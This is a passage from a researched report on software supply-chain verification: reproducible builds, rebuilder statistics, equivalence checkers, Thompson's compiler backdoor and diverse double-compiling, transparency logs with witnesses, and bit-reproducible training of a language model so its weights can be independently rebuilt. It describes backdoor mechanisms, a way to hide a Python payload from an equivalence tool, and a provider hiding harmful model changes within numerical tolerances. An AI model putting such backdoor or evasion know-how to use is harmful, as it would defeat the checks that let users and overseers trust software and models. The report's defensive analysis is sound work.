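| Random numbers and parallel work | Names or the order of results vary from run to run | Fix the random seed, and write results in a set order |

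Levsen's list of common causes is "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice and "all the rest". Many build tools now take their date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. NixOS, a Linux distribution that describes each package's build in a formal recipe, benefits from this, according to a comment by one of its developers (RaitoBezarius, 2024, *NixOS designed to be reproducible*).

Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that coordinates this work across distributions, continues to find new causes of unreproducible builds. In July it reported adding several to its catalog, including font software whose output depends on the time zone and packages that contain log files from their own build. The project also makes tools for finding such faults. One, disorderfs, makes the file system behave unpredictably to expose builds that depend on file order. Another, diffoscope, shows where two files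 differ.

### Rebuilding and comparing

When Debian's machines build a package, they also write a file that records the build environment. A rebuilder uses this file to install the same versions of the tools, repeats the build in isolation and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. The program rebuilderd automates these steps. Levsen counts five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora, and asks others to set up more so that users don't have to rely on one person's results. Debian users can also check the packages on their own machines. In Levsen's example, 60 of the 2,268 on one system were not reproducible.

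If three rebuilders with separate machines and administrators all get the published hash, an attacker who controls only the publisher's build machine can't have altered the file, because the other machines would have produced a different one. Users could then require a minimum number of matching rebuilds, such as two, before installing a package. By March 2026, Debian had packaged repro-threshold, an add-on that brings such a threshold to its installer (Debian, 2026).

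A match shows that the source and the recorded tools produce the published file, but the source could still be harmful. The rebuilders install the same compiler, so if it is corrupted, they could all produce the same corrupted file.

A mismatch shows only that something differs, but it can reveal faults nobody was looking for. In August 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that a package had stopped building reproducibly, which exposed an issue with the security policies of AppArmor, a tool that restricts what programs may do.

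### Rates for Debian, NixOS and Android apps

The older of Debian's two measures of reproducibility is a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds listed 36,485 packages (95.4% of the total) that passed it on ordinary PC processors in forky, Debian's next stable version. Another 3.3% built but produced different files, and 0.9% did not build.

The newer measure repeats the original build as closely as possible and compares the result with the package users receive. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of forky's packages for PC processors and 98.3% of its packages that run on any processor passed. Gevers (2026), a member of Debian's release team, notes that some people call this test easy, but considers it the one that matters to users because it covers the files they install.

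Debian has also begun to enforce reproducibility. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the testing branch if rebuilders can't reproduce it, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

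At these rates, a signer who refused every package without a matching rebuild would hold up about one in 36 of forky's PC packages, compared with one in six in Nikitin and colleagues' small sample from 2017. Levsen gives a lower rate, 82.7%, for security updates to the current stable version, so the same signer would hold up about one in six of the updates that users need most urgently. That rate comes from a small group of packages with 15 known failures, and rebuilders may not have reached some of the others yet.

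Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, found that more than 90.5% of packages in NixOS's April 2023 collection were reproducible bit for bit. The collection had over 70,000 packages, so reproducible builds can work for far more than a few carefully chosen programs. NixOS's strict recipes don't guarantee identical files, however, since about 9.4% of the packages failed. NixOS's minimal installation image was much more reproducible and remained so, which the study attributes to continuous monitoring.

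Reproducibility can also decay. F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, rebuilds apps when it publishes them. In a 2026 study summarized by Reproducible Builds, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those gave identical files, so they could confirm only about 78% again. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. Checking old releases therefore requires storing the tools and dependencies as well as the source.

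### Google's OSS Rebuild

Most packages on PyPI and npm come from developers who build and upload their own files. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) announced a Google project that rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. Its software determines how to build each package and issues provenance records for successful rebuilds, with no effort from the developers. Google (2025) argues that users then need not rely on the security of the developers' build systems, which tend to have complicated access rules.

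Dietrich and White (*No Snake Oil*, 2026) ran OSS Rebuild on 10,449 recent releases of popular Python packages, leaving out packages with compiled components because these are harder to reproduce. OSS Rebuild built 5,908 of the releases (56.5%). Of the resulting files, 1,131 (19.1%) were identical to the published ones, which is about 11% of all the releases tested. Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle, built more releases (68.0%), but only 15.4% of its files were identical.

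These figures would be higher by OSS Rebuild's standard, because Dietrich and White counted only files with the same hash. OSS Rebuild first removes differences in details such as archive compression, then compares what remains, according to Google's explanation quoted in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Willison, 2025).

Many attempts failed before a build started. In 29.0% of its failures, OSS Rebuild could not find or read a suitable published file to compare with, and in another 24.6% it could not identify or download the right source. A further 23.4% ended without the expected file. OSS Rebuild also could not build version 1.83.13 of LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in 2026, because it did not support the package's build tool.

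It can be hard to find the exact source commit a release was built from. Developers usually label the commit for each release with a tag, but they can move or delete tags later, and some releases come from a different commit. Reproducible Builds describes a study of 2,984 Python packages in which methods based on tags failed for 15%. Provenance records can also lead to the wrong commit. For version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun, the record named the commit that had started the release process, but a later commit had raised the version number. Macaron used the commit in the record and built version 1.5.1. Nothing malicious had happened, but a rebuilder who starts from the wrong commit can't confirm the release.

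### Accepting equivalent files

If only a fifth of the rebuilt files are identical to the originals, engineers will soon ignore an alarm that goes off for every mismatch. Some researchers therefore ask whether two files would behave the same even if their bytes differ. No program can answer that in every case, but a program can recognize many differences that don't affect behavior.

*DALEQ* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2025) compared Java packages published by their developers with independent rebuilds by Google and Oracle, covering 265,690 pairs of compiled files. In Google's rebuilds, 25.7% of the files differed from the developers' versions, and in Oracle's, 1.6% did.

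DALEQ turns each file into a database with one entry for each instruction or property, then applies rules that rewrite harmless variations into a standard form. It treats two files as equivalent when the resulting databases are identical. It also records which rules it used, so an engineer can check the reasoning.

One rule covers how Java compilers check that an object exists. Older compilers call the function getClass and discard the result, while newer ones call requireNonNull. The two functions return different things, so replacing one with the other could change a program's behavior. The rule therefore applies only where the surrounding instructions show that the program discards the result.

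DALEQ classified 90.8% of the differing files in Google's rebuilds as equivalent, and 85.9% in Oracle's. People still had to look at 3,384 files. Many of the remaining differences came from how compilers work, such as how they name hidden parts of a program. A constant value had changed in 152 files. Some of these constants were only folder paths on the build machine, but Dietrich and Hassanshahi warn that such a difference could also be a sign of tampering.

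The rules create a new risk because an attacker can try to hide malicious changes among the differences they ignore. Dietrich and Hassanshahi have no formal proof that two files always behave the same when DALEQ accepts them as equivalent. Two of the rules can hide a difference that matters if a program inspects its own structure while running. Dietrich and Hassanshahi think an attacker is highly unlikely to be able to exploit this, and users can remove those rules.

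Dietrich and White built a Python version. It accepted 4,374 (78.9%) of the 5,541 OSS Rebuild results whose source they had matched to the published package. They consider the worry about hidden malicious changes largely unjustified, because their rules remove only information that does not affect behavior. But they established this by reviewing the rules, without a machine-checked proof.

At least one of those rules looks too permissive. The tool ignores comments, the notes in source code that Python skips when it runs a program. But a Python program can open its own source file, find a comment and run the text in it. An attacker could put code that does this in the public repository, disguised as ordinary code, and put the payload in a comment that exists only in the published package. The tool would classify the clean and malicious versions as equivalent.

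### The compromised compiler

A rebuilder can read a program's source but has to trust the compiler that translates it. Thompson (1984) describes in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how to hide a backdoor in a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code.

The attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognizes the login program's source and adds a backdoor to the compiled program. A second change makes the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes again. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the result and restores the original source. Anyone who then compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler, which also produces a corrupted login program.

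Thompson built a working version of his self-copying compiler backdoor, and Cox (2023) runs the original code in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. According to Wheeler's web page on a defense against the attack, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson's compiler had a bug that made it one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed this and experimented until the self-copying part broke, perhaps without ever realizing what it was.

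Ordinary rebuilding can't detect such an attack if every rebuilder uses the corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler's defense, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler *A*, and write *X*(*s*) for the file that compiler *X* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling *s* with *A* itself. The defender chooses another compiler *T* and goes through three steps:

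1. Compile *s* with *T* to get *B* = *T*(*s*).
2. Compile *s* with *B* to get *C* = *B*(*s*).
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

*A* and *B* will normally contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if *A* is honest, both are translations of the same source, so they give the same output for the same input. Therefore *C* = *B*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) = *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor, *C* won't contain it, so *C* and *A* won't match.

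The method needs a compiler whose output does not vary from run to run, and a second compiler, *T*, that can compile its source. *T* may be slow, faulty or even contain a backdoor, as long as none of this affects the test. To pass the test, an attacker must also corrupt *T*, without knowing which compiler the defender will choose. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) extends the method to compilers that were built by a different compiler, gives a formal proof, and tests the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one.

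In practice the second compiler may not be very different from the first. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler from which others can build a whole system, got identical files on three Linux distributions. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because all three tests used versions of GCC and shared other components. A later test used a different compiler.

If the compiler passes the test, reviewers can judge it by its source. They still have to read the source and depend on the hardware, which is much harder to compare with its design.

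Known attacks on build tools have been simpler than Thompson's. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for making apps. By one estimate, it added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. Rebuilding an app with a genuine copy of Xcode could have exposed the tampering, because it was not in every copy.

### Would rebuilding have exposed SolarWinds and xz?

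SUNSPOT left the source repository clean, so comparing the released build with one from an uninfected machine would have exposed the tampering, but only if untampered builds of Orion were identical. If each build had its own timestamps, the altered component would have been one difference among many. Wheeler recommends verified reproducible builds against attacks of this kind, but Orion was closed source, so only someone with access to its code could have made one. SolarWinds now compares its own builds, which would not catch an attacker who altered all of them in the same way, and customers have to trust the company's report of the result.

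Independent rebuilding would have caught one of the npm attacks but probably missed another. ADMIN Magazine's *Google Introduces OSS Rebuild for Supply Chain Security* reports that OSS Rebuild won't issue an attestation for a package that contains code missing from its public repository. The malicious version of flatmap-stream contained such code, so it would have failed this test. The dforge-mcp release that contained GHAPPIER came from a commit in the project's own repository, so a rebuild from that commit would probably have matched the release.

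An ordinary rebuild of xz would have been falsely reassuring. A rebuilder who used the same release archive and settings as the distribution would have reproduced the backdoor, and the hashes would have matched.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the doctored helper file but not the payload, which was in both. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) reports that a NixOS contributor proposed a similar comparison after the attack. Malka considers it impractical because legitimate archives also often differ from their repositories.

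Malka proposes comparing the finished programs instead. NixOS would build xz once from the maintainer's archive and once from the repository, then compare the resulting copies of liblzma. Extra files in the archive wouldn't trigger a warning unless they affected the program. NixOS can't build xz only from the repository, because that requires a tool called autoconf, which NixOS can't build without xz. The second build therefore has to wait until the other tools are ready.

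Malka tried this on a clean version of xz and on the backdoored version 5.6.1, and each time the two libraries were identical. The hidden script activated the payload only in Debian and RPM package builds, so NixOS's library had never contained the backdoor. When Malka changed a setting to imitate an RPM build of 5.6.1, the libraries differed. The one built from the archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained a function that the attack had added.

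The title of Malka's article is therefore too strong, and Malka admits in a footnote that NixOS would not have found the backdoor without the changed setting. Debian or Fedora might have found it with the same comparison, since their builds met the script's conditions. But the comparison requires a package that builds identically every time. Malka found that xz did so in all 17 versions of the NixOS collection tested, from 2017 to 2023, but that GCC did not from 2017 to 2021.

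In the NixOS forum's discussion of the article *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, one reply corrects a detail about how NixOS unpacks source archives, which does not affect the test. An earlier thread, *Reconsider reusing upstream tarballs*, suggests regenerating the extra files in release archives and comparing them with the originals. But autoconf writes its exact version into the files it generates, so the person checking needs the version the maintainer used. PostgreSQL, the database project Freund works on, has solved this by making its release archives reproducible, so anyone can regenerate one from the repository and compare the hashes.

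## Transparency logs: what they prove and who checks them

A vendor could sign a second version of a program for a single customer. That customer's machine would accept it because the signature is genuine, and nobody else would know it existed, including a rebuilder who reproduces the published version. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of releases, is meant to prevent this. Its operator cannot alter past entries without leaving evidence, and the user's updater installs a release only if it comes with proof that it is in the log, where anyone can see it.

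### A log with eight entries

Suppose a log has eight entries, each with a package name, a version number and the hash of a file. The log's software hashes each entry, which gives *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The other pairs give *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. Repeating the step gives *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and hashing those two together gives the root hash, *R*₈. This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs a statement of the root hash and the number of entries, and the signed statement is called a checkpoint.

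To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The updater then does the following:

1. Hash the entry to get *h*₃.
2. Compute *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄).
3. Compute *h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).
4. Compute H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈) and compare the result with the signed root *R*₈.

To pass off a false entry, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which is impractical. The proof stays short because each doubling of the log adds only one hash. For a log of 2³⁰ entries (about a billion), the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

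Another kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the updater last saw the log when it had six entries and the root was *R*₆. The operator now supplies *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The updater checks that H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆) equals *R*₆ and that H(*h*₁₂₃₄, H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)) equals *R*₈. Both can match only if the first six entries are unchanged.

Neither proof shows that a release is the newest one. Valsorda lists this as a limitation of current logs in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. An updater therefore still needs something like The Update Framework's expiry dates to detect a freeze attack.

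### How witnesses prevent two histories

A dishonest operator can keep two trees. Suppose the first seven entries are the same in both, but the eighth is an ordinary release in the first tree and a special release for one target in the second. The operator sends the target a checkpoint for the second tree and everyone else a checkpoint for the first. All the proofs and signatures are valid, so nobody notices this "split view" unless someone compares the two checkpoints.

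A witness is an independent party that cosigns a log's checkpoints. It needs to store only the latest checkpoint it has signed for each log. To get a new cosignature, the log's operator must prove that the new tree extends the one the witness last signed. An honest witness that has signed one of two conflicting trees will therefore refuse to sign the other.

The number of cosignatures needed depends on what both updaters and monitors require. (A monitor reads a log's entries and looks for releases that should not be there.) Suppose *f* of *n* witnesses are dishonest, updaters require *k* cosignatures, and monitors require *m*. Any *k* witnesses and any *m* witnesses have at least *k* + *m* − *n* members in common. If this number is greater than *f*, a split view would need at least one honest witness to sign both trees, which it will not do. In Valsorda's example, updaters require 3 of 10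 cosignatures, so monitors need at least 8. The overlap can be as small as one witness, so a single dishonest witness could be enough to defeat that rule.

Valsorda's demonstration, a server that lists people's encryption keys, requires cosignatures from 2 of 3 witnesses by default. Geomys, the organization that runs the server, also runs one of the witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could show each of the other two witnesses a different tree and cosign both. Requiring monitors to collect all three cosignatures would prevent this.

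Monitors judge whether a log's entries are legitimate. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness for a log of firmware, the software built into devices, could not do this. Monitors rely on witnesses to ensure that monitors and users see the same entries. A log operator could also try to hide recent entries by sending monitors an old checkpoint, so monitors should check the dates on the cosignatures.

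### Compelled updates

If the witnesses are honest, a vendor who makes a special version for one person must publish it in the log, or that person's machine will refuse it. This matters most when someone with legal power over the vendor wants the special version.

On February 16, 2016, the FBI invoked a law from 1789 to demand that Apple write a special version of the iPhone's software. The FBI wanted to get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, and it needed Apple's help because the phone accepted only software that Apple had signed. Apple fought the demand publicly. But Ford (2016), in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, warns that a government could secretly order a company to hand over its signing key, or to sign a file and say nothing. Dividing the key among several employees would not help, because the order would apply to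 the whole company.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas et al., 2015) proposes that devices accept a release only if enough outside witnesses have cosigned it. Anyone who wants to send a target a false release must then control the vendor's key and the keys of all the required witnesses, or show the release to an honest witness, who can make it public. The witnesses might be other companies, civil-liberties groups and large customers in several countries, so no single court could compel them all.

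A witness that received a backdoored iOS 11.2.1 might not identify the backdoor, but it would detect that Apple had signed two different files with that version number. If Apple labeled the special file "11.2.1fbi" instead, the witness could detect that Apple had signed a version that almost no customer received. In either case, Ford expects security researchers to examine the file.

The device has to check the cosignatures before it installs the file. In some other designs, devices compare what they have received only afterward, which is called gossip. Ford points out that backdoored software can switch gossip off, and that whoever controls a phone or its internet connection can stop the phone from contacting anyone. Cosignatures arrive with the file, so the device can check them offline. It can also check a release offline if the release comes with an inclusion proof and a cosigned checkpoint.

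The cryptography would allow far more witnesses than anyone uses today. CoSi, a protocol by Syta and colleagues, combines the witnesses' signatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes. In a test that simulated 8,192 witnesses and long network delays on 32 machines, each signing round averaged slightly over two seconds. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Finding thousands of independent organizations willing to run a witness would be much harder than combining their signatures.

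Witnesses only prevent a special version from being secret. They would not have blocked the 2016 demand, which was public from the first day, because Apple could have complied by publishing the special version. A government could also make a vendor put a subtle flaw in the ordinary release, which every user would receive and any researcher could examine.

### Logs for Go, Pixel phones and Apple's servers

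Google runs a log for modules, the packages of the Go programming language. It records the name, version and hash of every module version that Google's download service handles. According to Go's *Proposal*, when a project has no stored hash for a public module, Go's software gets the hash from the log instead of relying on the first download. Valsorda reports that the software checks an inclusion proof for every module it downloads and that module authors do not have to manage keys.

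Authors can subscribe to GopherWatch, which notifies them when a new version of a module appears in the log. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* offers a way to look for a split view. Users upload the last signed root their machine received, and the service compares it with what it has received itself.

Google also logs Pixel system images, the files that contain the phones' operating system. One sample checkpoint covers only 611 entries, so a monitor could easily read the whole log. The checkpoint has cosignatures from two ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines built to run witness software. Transparency.dev says custodians in different places are using 15 of these devices. An earlier witness network, OmniWitness, covered the Go, Android and Sigstore logs, among others.

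These witnesses are less independent than they appear. Transparency.dev acknowledges that one organization, TrustFabric, is responsible for all 15 devices. TrustFabric is a team at Google, which also runs the Go and Pixel logs. Outside custodians make the devices harder to seize or tamper with, but an updater that required cosignatures from ten devices would still depend heavily on Google.

Other operators are joining. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists two witnesses that the network operator runs, one for testing and one for staging (final trials). As of April 2026, Google also offered only development and staging witnesses and was still preparing one for production. It warned against relying on the development witness.

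Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduces a service that runs AI models too large for a phone. Apple logs the software images for the service's servers and, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), promises that users' devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. A phone would therefore send no data to a server running a secret version made for that phone's user, provided the server hardware's proof is sound and Apple does not show that phone a different log.

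Apple invites outsiders to monitor the log. According to its announcement, quoted in Tsai (2024), Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers early access to the inspection tools, then released the tools to everyone and offered rewards for reports of security problems. Researchers can use them to check the log's consistency and to run the server software on a Mac. However, Apple's commitments, reposted on ComputerBase, allow up to 90 days between logging an image and publishing it, so a monitor may know that a release exists without yet being able to examine it.

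If a log stores only hashes, an operator who has lost a file looks just like one who refuses to hand over a malicious file. Valsorda therefore advises operators to save the original data before they log its hash.

### Sigstore and provenance records

Sigstore's log, Rekor, records signing events from many unrelated projects. An entry for a Python package can show which repository and automated workflow requested the signature. Package collections have adopted Sigstore for provenance records and similar signed statements. Sigstore dates the adoption to May 2024 for Homebrew, November 2024 for PyPI and January 2025 for Maven Central.

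Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, built a release system from Sigstore's components and describe how it issues and checks a signature:

1. The build system identifies itself to a signing service with an access token tied to a user.
2. The service generates a key pair for this one signature and gets a certificate that links the public key to the user for a short time.
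3. The service signs the hash of the file or provenance record and deletes the private key.
4. Rekor records the signature and certificate and returns an inclusion proof with the time.
5. Before running the software, the user's machine checks the signature, the inclusion proof and whether the named signer is on its list of approved ones. It also checks that the logged time falls within the certificate's period of validity.

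Without the logged time, a user who checks the software a year later could not tell whether someone signed it before the certificate expired. Rekor's newer version leaves timestamping to a separate service.

Someone who steals an authorized account or access token can still pass every check, as the attacker at dforge-mcp did. The log entry then exposes the theft only if someone reads it.

Fotiou and colleagues note that detection can take as long as the interval between a monitor's checks. In their system, entries also took about 12 minutes to appear in Rekor. The GHAPPIER release was the newest version of its package for less than 36 minutes. With the same 12-minute delay, a monitor would have had to check at least every 23 minutes to be sure of raising an alarm in that time.

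Fotiou and colleagues suggest that users could accept a release only after its entry has been in the log for a set period. This gives maintainers time to react to an entry they did not expect, but only if a monitor is watching the log. They assume that enough outside auditors exist but do not say who they would be.

### Who reads the entries

A transparency log does little to limit the damage from an attack if nobody reads it. It may still deter attackers, who cannot know in advance whether anyone will look, so Valsorda's claim that logs are "useless without monitoring" is a little too strong.

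Nobody seems to have published a count of how many maintainers monitor any of these logs. The nearest thing is a speed measurement in NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. NVIDIA wanted to detect anyone using the release identity of AICR, one of its software projects, to sign something other than an AICR release. AICR signs with one-time keys and no email address, so the first version of Rekor offered no way to search for its entries. A monitor had to read the entire log, and NVIDIA's scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. A faster monitor might have kept up, but few volunteer maintainers could have run one.

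Rekor's second version stores entries in files that a monitor can download in bulk, 256 entries at a time. NVIDIA reports that this makes scans about a hundred times faster, so that one process can keep up with the whole log. Sigstore announced this version in *Rekor v2 GA* in October 2025 and promised to build in witnessing, which it enabled in a release the next month.

However, Sigstore says its public service will keep the first version as the default "for the foreseeable future", because switching would break older client programs, and a planned move to signatures that resist quantum computers will break clients too. Projects such as AICR can still choose the new log. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, October 2025) introduced a searchable copy of the public log. This makes it easier to look for past misuse, though anyone who searches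 only the copy has to trust that it is complete.

The monitoring software is also recent. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security company's work to get Sigstore's rekor-monitor ready for production use. By December 2025, anyone with a GitHub repository could run the monitor and receive a warning when someone used their signing identity. A hosted service that would require maintainers only to fill in a web form was still a possible next step. The public log's key had been in use since January 2021, so for almost five years most maintainers probably had no easy way to monitor the log.

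An alert about an unexpected signature would be most useful against thieves. In the second of the two attacks on LiteLLM, the thief used the official release pipeline, so a maintainer could have received notice of a release nobody had planned. Alerts are less useful against a maintainer who plans a malicious release, and that maintainer may be the one receiving them. Jia Tan was already the contact for Google's automated bug reports on xz.

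### SolarWinds and xz in a log

If SolarWinds had logged its releases, the log would have contained the backdoored Orion files with their correct hashes and valid signatures. A monitor comparing the entries with the company's release plan would have found that they matched. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz would also have looked normal, because Jia Tan had the right to publish them.

A log would have been more useful once someone had found the backdoors. Investigators could have listed every logged release and checked whether the attackers had also sent a special version to a few customers. Customers could have looked up the hash of their own copy in the log. In the design by Nikitin and colleagues, the signed files also stay public, so an attacker cannot quietly replace a malicious release with a clean one.

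A transparency log would not have shown who installed the backdoored SolarWinds versions, because it records only which releases exist. An updater that receives the proof with the file does not need to contact the log. SolarWinds would still have needed its download records to arrive at the figure of 18,000 customers.

Neither attacker needed a special release for each target. The SolarWinds attackers sent the same backdoor to thousands of customers, then chose about 100 to exploit. They installed TEARDROP through the backdoor, not through SolarWinds' release process, so it would not have appeared in a log of releases. Everyone who used an affected xz package had the same backdoored library, but only someone with the attacker's private key could use the backdoor.

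A transparency log makes it harder to send a malicious release secretly to one target. This pushes attackers toward releasing the code to many users, any of whom might find it. FireEye, one of SUNBURST's recipients, discovered it.

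## Rebuilding a neural network: experiments in repeatable training

If an inspector model's weights are in a transparency log, all parties can confirm that they have the same file. They cannot tell from the log whether that file came from the training data they approved. To check that, someone independent has to repeat the training, as a rebuilder repeats the build of a program.

The source of a training build is the data, the training program, the starting weights and the random seed, a number from which the program derives its random choices. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, also counts the training settings, the exact software versions and the hardware as inputs, and points out that a developer can publish every ingredient and still leave outsiders unable to produce the same weights. Even the most demanding tier of the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation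 scheme for grading AI releases, doesn't guarantee a bit-identical rebuild. The main obstacle to such a rebuild is the way computers add numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so a computer has to round the result of almost every operation. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show the consequence with three numbers in a common 16-bit format:

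- (65,504 + (−65,504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second line, the sum in parentheses should be −65,503. The format cannot represent that number, because its values are 32 apart at that size. The computer rounds the sum to −65,504, which loses the 1.

Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum, and the change a training step makes to each weight is a sum of contributions from all the examples in that step. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, save time by splitting these sums into parts and adding the parts simultaneously. The split depends partly on the chip. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips add a block of 16 products in two stages of eight, while the later Hopper chips add all 16 in one stage and keep one more bit of precision.

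The batch size, the number of examples a chip processes together, also affects the order of addition. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that NVIDIA's matrix library picks a routine based on the dimensions of the matrices. One routine may add the numbers from start to finish, while another first splits them into groups.

Dividing the work among several chips has a similar effect. One chip might add eight numbers from left to right, while two chips would each add four and then combine their subtotals. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) changed only the number of GPUs that shared each layer of the language model Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 4%.

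The weights were the same in all those tests. During training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit can grow. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that two runs differing only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models, which disagree about individual examples.

An honest rebuild will therefore usually have a different hash from the original, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Checkers could instead accept small numerical differences, but Badash and colleagues object that a dishonest provider might hide a harmful change among them, and that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against an attacker.

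### Open-1B: the same bits on different machines

Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. In September 2026, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues reported in *Open-1B* that they had trained a language model so that an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and an ordinary processor can each repeat any training step and get exactly the same bits. Their company, Gensyn, wrote an arithmetic library for this, RepOps, and software that fixes the order of the data and of communication between machines.

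| What differs between machines | Rule in Open-1B |
|---|---|
| The order in which chips add a long sum | Use one order everywhere |
| Whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds | Always round twice |
| Whether a chip keeps numbers extremely close to zero | Always replace them with zero |
| Whether a chip divides by a number or multiplies by its reciprocal | Always multiply by the reciprocal |
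| The random numbers a chip generates from a seed | Compute each number directly from the seed and its position |
| Which examples each GPU receives | Take them from one numbered sequence for the whole run |

The rule about numbers near zero exists because Apple's GPUs discard them. The other chips could keep them, but every machine has to discard them for the results to match.

To follow the last rule, Gensyn cut the training text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens (words or parts of words). With 48 GPUs, GPU 5 processes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU processes each window, but each training step still uses the same windows.

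The finished model has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, which took about 28 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. After each restart the cluster repeated some steps, so the team could compare the hashes from both passes. This was a practical test of repeatability, though on the same kind of hardware.

Gensyn released the final weights, all the training text, the training code, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) for every 100th step, and a program for auditing steps. During the run, the cluster also hashed its data, weights and other training state at every step. To check a step, an auditor's machine does the following:

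1. Load the state from before the step, and reconstruct the step's examples from the seed.
2. Do the first GPU's share of the work, which is to run the model on its examples and calculate how the weights should shift.
3. Do the same for the other 47 GPUs in turn, adding up their contributions in the groupings that the cluster used.
4. Update the weights, and compare the hash of the new state with the published one.

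For a step between two checkpoints, the auditor presumably has to start from the earlier checkpoint and replay the steps in between.

An auditor can do all this on one machine, but slowly. Going by the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight GPUs, a single H100 would need roughly 15 minutes for a typical step and more than two years for the whole run. The researchers therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. The volunteers would need to divide the steps among themselves, because if they chose at random, they would have to do about 12 times as much work before they had probably covered every step. Everyone else would have to trust their reports, just as Debian's users trust its rebuilders. The paper does not report how many steps anyone has audited.

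Open-1B's training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than the same design in a well-optimized version of PyTorch, the standard software. Those figures leave out hashing, which added about six seconds per step and raised the slowdown on the full cluster from 5.2 to about 6.7 times. Gensyn had already saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, repeatable training on one eight-GPU machine was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch.

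The model's quality suffered as well. Because of the slowdown and limited resources, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. The 8-bit arithmetic also lowered quality, since a 16-bit comparison run learned to predict text somewhat better from the same data.

All of Open-1B's auditors depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If RepOps contained a backdoor, the original run and every replay could contain it too, and their hashes would still match. Thompson's corrupted compiler poses the same problem for people who rebuild programs. An independently written library that followed the same rules would be a useful check.

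### Who pays for exact arithmetic

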